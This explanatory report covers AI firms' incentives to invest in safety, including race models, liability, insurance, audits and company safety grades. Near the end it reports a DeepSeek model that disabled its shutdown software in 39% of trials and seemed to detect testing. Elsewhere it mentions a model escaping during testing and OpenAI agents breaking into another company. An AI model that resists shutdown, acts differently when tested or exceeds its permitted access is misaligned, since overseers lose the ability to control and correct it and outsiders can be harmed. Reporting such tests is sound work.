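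### How much effort is there?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI publish little about their safety staff. A Bloomberg columnist whose article appeared in Mint asked them for numbers. They declined, so the columnist commissioned a count from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. In March 2026, Glass.ai identified 373 people at the four companies who worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

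Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. Its count may be too high because it included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties (payments for reporting faults). But it probably missed people who don't describe their work online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, though none offered a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks. If Glass.ai found only one in three of the people who should count, the real share across the four companies would be about 10%.

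Estimates of total spending are worse. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts the world's spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million, which would be about one dollar in every million of world output. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) The post, written under a pseudonym with the help of AI, gives no source for the total. It also doesn't separate philanthropic from government money or say whether the total includes spending by companies. It compares the total with Jones's results and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. This factor has the same problem with units as Jones's results, and the $100 million may leave out most of the work done inside companies.

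In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week in July went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Safety here includes work on alignment (getting systems to act as people intend), interpretability (finding out how they work inside) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

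These figures are Anthropic's own and cover a single week. Anthropic calls them conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also warns that some safety research relies more on people than on compute. Safety's share of staff time could therefore be higher than its share of compute.

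A rough conversion into dollars casts doubt on the $100 million total. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If the July week was typical, 6% of that would be about $540 million, though the true amount must be lower because much of the compute served customers. Even a quarter of the $540 million would exceed Impatient_Longtermist's figure for the whole world in 2024. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's prospectus for investors doesn't disclose its spending on safety research and describes the returns on that spending as unclear.

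Gan cites a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 6% is a share of compute and covers only safety.

Counting safety papers would reduce the dependence on companies, but it would miss the work they keep private and give a short note the same weight as a year-long project. People also disagree about which papers are about safety.

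### Safety work that makes models more capable

The dispute is about whether to count work that improves both safety and capability as safety spending, such as the reliability improvements that prompted Blomquist and colleagues to warn of "safety-washing". If a company would have done such work for profit anyway, including it in the safety budget makes the company look more careful than it is. But any accidents the work prevents are still a safety benefit, even if the company did it for profit.

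Where to draw the line between safety and capabilities work depends on the purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for rules that would limit the compute companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would have a reason to relabel their work to escape such a limit, so the proposal sensibly counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. But a safety share calculated with this definition is likely to be too low, so it is unreliable evidence that companies underinvest.

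Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish their use of compute regularly and have independent auditors check it. Their example lists research separately from "safeguard classifiers", programs that watch for dangerous uses of a model. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so it presumably excludes the compute these programs use when they run for customers.

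In judging underinvestment, a project's effects matter more than whether it is labelled safety or commercial work. If a project would cost a company $10 million, earn it $8 million and spare other people $5 million of harm, the company would turn it down, even though the total benefit of $13 million exceeds the cost. That would be underinvestment, although the project is partly commercial. But if the project also brought dangerous systems closer and so added $6 million of expected harm, it would no longer be worth doing. To judge this kind of work, we need to know whether the company would do it anyway, how much harm it prevents and how much danger it adds.

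### Could more money be used well?

If the number of capable safety researchers were fixed, doubling the funding would mostly raise their salaries. New people can learn the work, but that takes time, and experienced researchers have to teach them. A sudden increase in grants might therefore achieve little in its first few years.

A shortage of researchers is a weaker excuse for an AI company, which already employs many of the people who could do safety work. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The company could move some of those researchers to safety without waiting for new ones to be trained. This would slow other projects, which is a cost of safety effort but not evidence that the effort would fail.

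Too much money could also do harm. In a comment on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, one reader pointed out that many people in the field accuse one another of making the risk worse through badly planned projects. The reader feared that spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. Jones's formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes that spending never raises the risk. But $100 billion is about a thousand times the post's estimate of spending in 2024. Even if the reader is right about spending that much, another $100 million might still be useful.

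### The benefits of faster progress

The strongest counterargument is that companies may also have too little reason to move fast. When a company releases a better model, it receives what its customers pay, but the customers often gain more than that. Other people gain too, such as patients who live longer because a scientist used the model to find a drug.

Jones's spending model leaves this out because it takes the development of AI as given. In an earlier paper on whether to develop AI at all, he found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are uncertain whether the benefits of slowing frontier AI would outweigh the downsides. They want policies that slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up. Delay might also increase the danger. Gan cites Trammell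 and Aschenbrenner's result that faster technological progress can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is also risky.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. Delaying it by a year for more safety work would then lead to 60 million deaths, as many as a 0.75% risk of extinction would cause on average. The delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. That is three quarters of the risk for someone who thinks it is 1%, but only about 4% of it for someone who thinks it is 20%. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the necessary reduction would be 0.075 percentage points.

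This calculation leaves out higher incomes, which favour speed, and future generations, which favour caution. It also doesn't show that companies are too slow. Part of what a company earns by releasing first is money its rivals would otherwise have earned, so it may rush even though it receives only a fraction of the benefits of its work.

In Gan's model, safety research delays new capabilities if it takes compute from capability research, but not if it takes compute from customers. If customers can use the compute that becomes free once development is finished, finishing early is valuable, and it is usually better to take the compute for safety from customers. If they can't, some should come from capability research too. The best source also depends on how much compute research already uses. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier laboratory, where at least 73% of compute spending went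 to purposes other than serving paying customers. At that level, customers lose less if the compute comes from capability research, even if they could use all the compute freed when development ends.

Society can invest too little in both safety and speed, because it could fund more of each by consuming less of other things. A government grant that trains new safety researchers need not delay any medical discovery. The benefits of speed count against safety effort only when the two compete for the same compute, people or time. The case for more safety research is therefore stronger than the case for delay, if the extra money buys useful work. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% can consistently support more safety research while opposing a pause.

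## Does competition make AI firms spend too little on safety?

A firm that releases its AI system first wins customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, so it may skip safety work to release sooner. In most models of such a race, competition makes AI more dangerous. In a model of ordinary product faults, however, competition makes some firms more careful. The results differ mainly because the models differ in who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

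### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

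A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival builds an AI that works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60%. If it wins, its AI works 90% of the time, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team can reason the same way and cut its own safety.

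Once both teams have cut safety to 0.5, neither gains by cutting further. A team that went down to 0.4 would again win about 60% of the time, but its expected value would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. The race therefore ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected value is half what it would have been if both had kept complete safety.

The same reasoning gives a rule for n teams. A small cut of ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

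s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

### What makes the race more dangerous

With five teams in the example instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, because a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by cutting safety. If hostility (e) falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, though five still have a 60% chance of disaster. At the original level of hostility, doubling the range of capabilities also leads two teams to choose complete safety, because a small cut in safety then rarely changes who wins. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

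They also found, to their surprise, that knowing about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams know both capabilities, the stronger team will win, but it has to lower its safety level until the weaker one no longer gains by undercutting it. That level equals its lead, so a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1. The average lead is a third, so the chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know neither capability. With e at 0.5, the teams would be completely safe if they knew neither capability, but the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own and 42% if both teams know both.

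*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, finds that secrecy makes it harder for firms to keep an understanding to go slowly. In its model, two firms watch each other and can change their speed at any time. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys an AI model can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. AI companies compete over many years and do react to one another, so secrecy probably hurts cooperation between them more than it calms the race.

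### More firms and bigger budgets

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes doom less likely but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

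When there are more than a critical number of firms, firms race to reach AGI even though reaching it has negative expected value. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose that being first to build AGI is worth 100 to a firm if the AGI turns out safe, and that every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, reaching AGI is worth −20 to the winner (40 minus 60). But a firm that leaves a four-way race expects −60 if the others carry on at the same risk. If it stays, its one-in-four chance of being first adds 10, so it expects −50. All four firms stay, although each would prefer that nobody built AGI. This is the replaceability argument applied to firms, and it fails if one firm's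 departure would reduce the risk by more than ten percentage points, because the firm would then do better to leave.

In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed, but more dangerous if it is above. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI safer in a crowded market but more dangerous in one with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. To apply this, a government would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number, which presumably depends on how dangerous AGI is and how much the winner gains, both of which are disputed.

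*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the one-laboratory model from the previous section to three rival laboratories. They share the risk of catastrophe, and the one that arrives first has the best chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory accepts the delay. (When the hazard is small, it is about equal to the probability of catastrophe.) If one rule bound all three and maximised their joint profits, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough. A laboratory that chooses alone requires 0.75 points, because it counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. The chance to take the prize from its rivals raises this to 8.3 points.

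In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Two racing laboratories would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance. Under the common rule, the three laboratories would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. The rule is based only on the laboratories' own profits, so even selfish laboratories would slow down a great deal if they could all do it together.

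Gan assumed the 18 months and then chose a strength for the contest that would explain it, so these figures cannot show that real laboratories race this fast. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and is not an estimate. The model is more useful for comparing causes. If the prize did not depend on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If each laboratory counted all the hazard its own research added but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33%. Each cause strengthens the other, so the contest's share of the difference between racing and the common rule depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, that share is about 65%, or 44% if the initial risk is 25%.

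The models differ on how much one firm can slow its rivals by slowing down itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, if only one laboratory adopts the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. They may even speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. One firm's restraint therefore achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

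Gan also describes how the race could end if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But companies publish late and keep some work private, and their findings would also reach foreign rivals.

### Could slowing down be the selfish choice?

Grace argued in TIME that AI differs from a classic arms race, which one side can win. The winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be bad even for the person who rushes. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one of them considers sprinting because he believes he can sprint more carefully than someone else in the crowd.

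Whether she is right about a particular firm depends partly on what coming second would mean for it. Suppose that winning with a safe AI is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If two firms are both careful, there is no disaster and each wins half the time. If only one sprints, it wins, but there is a 30% chance of disaster. If both sprint, each is equally likely to win and the chance of disaster is 50%. A firm then expects the following:

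| | Second place worth 0.8 | Second place worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| It sprints, its rival is careful | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| It is careful, its rival sprints | 0.56 | 0 |
| Both sprint | 0.45 | 0.25 |

If second place is worth nothing, each firm does better by sprinting whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. Raising the value of second place to 0.8 makes being careful the better choice, again whatever the rival does.

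People at the same company can have different stakes in winning the race. An engineer whose company loses can find another job, so second place is nearly as good for her as winning, and far better than dying in a disaster. For an investor with all her money in the company, losing the race may be almost as bad financially as a disaster. Grace similarly writes that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might.

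*Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how dangerous a race must be before slowing down pays for firms that care only about profit. Suppose two firms are level and just at the limit of what safety research can handle, beyond which they face a constant yearly hazard. They do better by slowing down together than by racing if this hazard is at least as large as the growth in profits they give up. For example, if racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and the safe pace is half as fast, slowing down means giving up 10 percentage points of profit growth a year, so the hazard would have to be at least 10% a year. People outside the firms would want them to slow down at a much lower hazard.

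At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are stable, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but doesn't rule out a race. Grace's argument is therefore strongest when the danger is large and the firms believe it is. At lower levels of danger, racing can be in each firm's own interest and still leave everyone else worse off.

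### Ordinary errors

In Tsoy's model of travel agencies, whose chatbots make ordinary errors and not catastrophic ones, an agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b/n^β,

where n now stands for the amount of safety training data behind the chatbot. The cost with perfect training is a, b sets the size of the extra cost from errors, and β sets how quickly more data removes them. If b is 10 cents and β is 0.5, then 100 units of data reduce the cost of errors to 1 cent per sale, and 400 units reduce it to half a cent. These costs include fines and lost reputation, and they fall on the agency whose chatbot made the error.

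The agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits, because a safer chatbot wins customers from rivals and the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch. If β is 0.5 and five agencies sell moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply about 76% more safety data than would be best for the industry. Firms in a race also try to take business from one another, but through speed rather than safety.

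Firms can invest more than is best for the industry as a whole and still invest too little for society. In the same example, the agencies invest about 5% less than would be best if their customers' gains from cheaper products also counted, even before counting the harm that errors do to customers. More competitors can also weaken the incentive to invest, because each agency sells less and so gains less from a lower cost per sale.

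The company that provides the language model may invest too little because, in the main version of the economic model, it bears none of the cost of errors and earns only its fees. If it charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power, it receives half of what its training saves the agencies. The agencies might together be willing to pay for more training, but each negotiates separately. This matters for frontier AI because the developers of the most capable models are usually in the provider's position.

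### How harm reaches a firm's accounts

Competition encouraged the agencies to be careful because each bore the consequences of its own errors. Real firms suffer for the harm they cause when customers leave, their reputation declines, or a court orders them to compensate victims. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from those that hurt outsiders. If a coding agent shuts down a customer's systems, the customer can switch to another firm. But if a model escapes during testing and commits crimes against strangers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, the victims may not be customers who can switch.

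Reputation covers part of this gap, since customers may avoid a firm that has harmed other people. But Trout cites studies that find reputation less effective when there are more competitors or their products are more alike. AI companies also share a reputation. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 hurt the whole nuclear industry, and an AI disaster could do the same to the AI industry. A company that considers only its own losses will ignore the damage to its competitors and do too little to prevent such a disaster.

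Courts can make a firm pay for harm to strangers, but the firm can't pay more than it owns. Suppose that a firm is worth $10 billion and could lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The value of doing so depends on how large the accident would be:

| Damage from the accident | Value to society | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
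| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million |

Liability therefore never gives the firm a reason to spend more than $100 million on this measure. It gives the firm even less reason to make a disaster smaller. If a $1 trillion accident has a 1% chance, a measure that would limit the damage to $100 billion is worth $9 billion to society but nothing to the firm, which would be bankrupt either way.

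Trout mentions a small effect in the other direction. In a disaster, victims would take money that the firm hadn't spent on prevention, so with a 1% chance of disaster, each dollar of prevention costs the firm about 99 cents. But Trout also cites studies of environmental accidents, which found strong evidence that firms take less care when they can't pay for all the damage.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) derives how much liability a developer would have to face before waiting became better than racing. If that amount is more than everything the developer owns, a court can't make the developer pay it after a disaster, so someone else has to charge for the risk or limit it beforehand.

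### Mandatory insurance

Governments could require developers to insure against catastrophic damage. Without insurance, a firm worth $10 billion that faces a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion accident expects to lose only $100 million a year, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A policy that covered all the damage would cost at least $1 billion a year. A safety measure that halved the risk would save the firm about $500 million a year in premiums, ten times what it would save without insurance. The law would have to require the policy because a firm that could never pay such damages has no financial reason to insure against them.

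But the premium has to fall when the firm becomes safer. If the insurer can't tell how careful a developer is, careful and careless developers will pay the same, and neither will lose its own $10 billion in an accident. Insurance would then make them less careful. In other industries, according to Trout, some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout also cites evidence from drilling that mandatory insurance can improve outcomes.

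For AI, Trout proposes one specialised insurer to cover a few large developers against catastrophes, ideally as a mutual owned by those developers. Without competitors, it would be under less pressure to charge too little. It could also gain from funding safety research that helps all its members, as car insurers did when they jointly paid for a research institute.

Setting the premium would be hard because there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Trout does not estimate how much safer insurance would make the industry. An insurer can also run out of money. Five developers worth $10 billion each could not together cover a $100 billion accident, so a mutual insurer owned by them would need outside capital. With that capital, mandatory insurance could correct safety incentives for much larger accidents than liability can, but some disasters would still be too expensive for anyone to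 cover.

### Audits

Auditors can require precautions before any harm occurs, whatever the firm is worth. The effect depends on what they check. In Tsoy's model, a modest safety standard for the provider's AI model shifts work to the provider without raising total effort, because the travel agencies cut back on their own safety training. Total effort rises only if the standard exceeds the level they would have reached anyway. A standard for the finished chatbot avoids this problem, though in either case a very strict standard could make firms stop offering or using the AI model. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which real auditors can't guarantee.

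In a race, firms may respond to a safety requirement by going faster. In Gan's model, when all three laboratories have to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on research speed as well, it would be about 4%. But the model probably exaggerates this response. It leaves out revenue from customers, so the laboratories can stop serving them and give all their remaining computing power to research, whereas real companies need revenue to cover their costs.

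Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing themselves to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development. Gan concludes that its audits could make AI safer but would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from going faster.

Auditors could help firms slow down if they also reported how advanced each firm's unreleased models were. Firms would then find it harder to build a secret lead, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* identifies as an obstacle to restraint.

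### When safety has to pay for itself

Companies do some safety work even when no law requires it, because accidents cost them money. A company that cares only about profit spends on safety until another dollar spent on it earns as much as another dollar spent on capabilities. If someone else offers to do more of this safety work for free, the company has less reason to pay for it.

Suppose a company has $100 million and spends $10 million of it on safety and $90 million on capabilities. A charity then does $5 million of safety work that the company would otherwise have paid for. This is like giving the company $5 million in cash. If the company keeps the same proportions, it will want $10.5 million of safety work in total, so it cuts its own safety spending to $5.5 million. The charity's $5 million therefore adds only $0.5 million to safety, and the other $4.5 million goes to capabilities.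 The offset is even larger in Tsoy's model, where the travel agencies cut their own safety training by the full amount of any useful training the provider adds, as long as they still do some themselves.

The same could happen to an employee who spends her evenings improving a product's safeguards. Her manager may decide the product is now safe enough and give the next position to the capabilities team. She is likely to achieve more with work the company would not have paid for, such as research with no commercial use or protection for people who are not customers. She could also help design a standard the company can't fall below, or find evidence that persuades managers to value safety more.

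The offset is rarely complete. Budgets and teams don't change overnight, and some managers care about safety for its own sake. Making safety methods cheaper or better also differs from adding hours of work. In one of Gan's calculations, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their speed. They race faster in response, so the chance falls only to 66%, but about three quarters of the benefit remains. It can also matter who does the work, because someone who worries about the danger may look for problems that a colleague with a target to meet would ignore. Researchers could measure the offset by checking whether companies cut their own safety spending after outside funders start paying for similar work.

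After a visible accident, customers and governments watch safety more closely, which can make further precautions a better investment for companies. This suggests that preventing small accidents may do little good in the long run, because it removes warnings that would have made companies and governments more careful. It would still be better to prevent them, because small accidents hurt people too and nobody can be sure in advance that an accident will stay small. Publishing near misses would let other people learn about the danger without anyone getting hurt.

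## What does the conduct of AI firms show?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so it drew on economic theory and on other industries. Early airlines, for example, had high fixed costs and thin profits, and some cut corners on safety to keep fares low. The report saw similar pressures in AI, but noted that a firm could lose its users' trust by releasing a risky model.

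Little has changed since then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats how far companies keep their voluntary safety commitments as an open question. Outsiders have rarely checked, because most of the commitments are recent, companies publish little, and no standard audit exists. Tsoy's October 2026 paper on safety investment presents a theoretical model and has no data on spending. The staff counts and compute shares discussed earlier give a measure of some companies' safety work, but they can't establish how much would be worth doing.

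The remaining evidence is indirect. Outsiders have graded companies and counted the safety tests they publish. How companies acted when a precaution became expensive is also informative, since even a selfish firm will take cheap precautions.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine leading AI developers, and none scored above a C+. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as governance and testing for dangerous abilities. It drew on company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

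The table compares these scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from July of the previous year.

| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | Yes |
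| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit. xAI's score almost halved in the first edition for which it sent no answers, but reviewers also criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

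Some indicators depend on whether a company agrees with the institute. One gives credit for taking part in the survey, and another for endorsing a 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that doesn't endorse the call because it thinks a ban would do more harm than good loses credit, however carefully it tests its models.

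The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies claim and may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as safety culture. It also cannot see what companies spend to stop thieves from copying their models. Above all, the reviewers graded companies against absolute standards and did not compare the cost of each precaution with its benefit. A grade of D might therefore mean that a company is leaving out precautions well worth their cost, or that the reviewers want more precautions than are worthwhile.

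Six of the seven companies graded in both years improved, most of them slightly. Their models became much more capable over that year, which probably raised the best level of effort. In the example from the first section, where doubling the effort halves the probability of harm, the best level of effort doubles when the potential harm quadruples. A company can therefore improve its practices and still fall further behind that level. But nobody can convert a change of 0.2 in a grade into a change in effort, and the indicators and the panel also changed somewhat between the two years.

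The reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether a model helps people cause harm, for the flagship models in the index. Almost none had obtained an independent review of its safety evaluations. Such a review mainly benefits the public, while a bad result would hurt the company that paid for it, so a selfish company has little reason to ask for one.

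OpenAI also told the institute that outside experts finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". Testing that late can still protect customers, but it can't prevent harm during that internal use. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so this criticism didn't depend on the break-ins in July.

### Published safety tests in China

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, used a narrower measure. It counted only specific findings about a named model, for example on harmful output, privacy or resistance to attempts to get around its safeguards, and excluded general statements that a company had tested a model for safety. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found published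 safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine had results by the day of their launch.

The percentage is low partly because SemiAnalysis, as Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains, did not apply the results for a company's main model to that model's other sizes and versions. If every model came in five versions and the 31 results all belonged to different models, companies would have published results for about 18% of their models. The count also includes 116 research models, but excluding them would raise the share to 4.2% at most.

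SemiAnalysis warned against using the count to rank companies by safety, because companies name and divide their releases differently. It gave no comparable figure for American companies, some of which publish long safety reports for their major models. It found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

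These figures measure disclosure, and companies may have run many tests without publishing them. Other organisations test their models too. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The academy's tests have found serious risks, but it has mostly not named the models concerned.

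A company can use private test results to fix its model, but customers can't use them to choose a safer product. Being careful therefore wins the company fewer customers, which weakens its incentive to invest in safety. Outsiders also have to pay for their own tests. Z.ai reported no results on how well its GLM-5.2 model resists hijacking, in which an attacker tries to take control of a model working as an agent. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, ran its own hijacking tests.

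Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mostly cover applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. A company that does only what the law requires would therefore publish very little. Some people in the Chinese industry told Asia Society that American limits on chip exports leave them with less computing power for testing. That could explain why a company runs fewer tests, but not why it would leave existing results unpublished.

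A rare public test of a named Chinese model appeared at the end of October. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 without money or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model did better than earlier versions in several tests. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown lowered this to 2%.

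If that result holds in normal use, adding a sentence to the model's instructions would be a precaution that takes almost no effort, and DeepSeek could add it once for everybody. Now, each user has to know about the problem and write the sentence. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently elsewhere.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

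In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to making superintelligent AI safe. It set up a team called Superalignment for this work and warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Trout describes Superalignment as the company's only team devoted to the safety and control of future superhuman systems. In May 2024, the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it was spreading the work across its research groups. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never given it close to 20%.

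This is unusually good evidence of underinvestment, because OpenAI itself had described the danger and named a precaution that it considered worthwhile. If Fortune's account is right, the team kept asking for more compute, and the company preferred to use it for something else. The repeated requests suggest that OpenAI didn't fall short of its plan for an innocent reason, such as finding that its researchers had no good use for so much compute.

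The account comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have been on the losing side of the dispute. OpenAI may also have chosen 20% as a round number that would attract researchers, not because it had calculated the benefits. In that case, a failure to reach 20% would show that OpenAI broke a promise, but not that 20% was the right amount.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it acquired later. If OpenAI's compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total, even if the safety team used all of it at once. Outsiders could have checked much more easily a pledge to spend a fixed share of each year's compute on safety and publish how it was used.

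### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it couldn't make a model adequately safe. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that commitment. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that pausing while others continued would not make the world safer, because less careful developers would then set the pace.

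This is the replaceability argument again, and the models of competition differ on how much rivals slow down when one firm does. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that a convincing commitment also slows competitors, Anthropic gave up some influence over its rivals when it dropped the pledge.

One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to the institute's index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. But the index doesn't show that Anthropic's retreat caused theirs. All four firms face similar competition and could have reached the same decision separately.

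The timing fits the theory that private incentives limit safety effort. A company gives up almost nothing by promising to pause while dangerous models are years away, but keeping the promise requires a larger sacrifice as those models get closer. A company that keeps such promises only while they are easy to keep would behave as these four did. But a company that cared only about the public could also drop the promise if it came to believe that its rivals would not stop.

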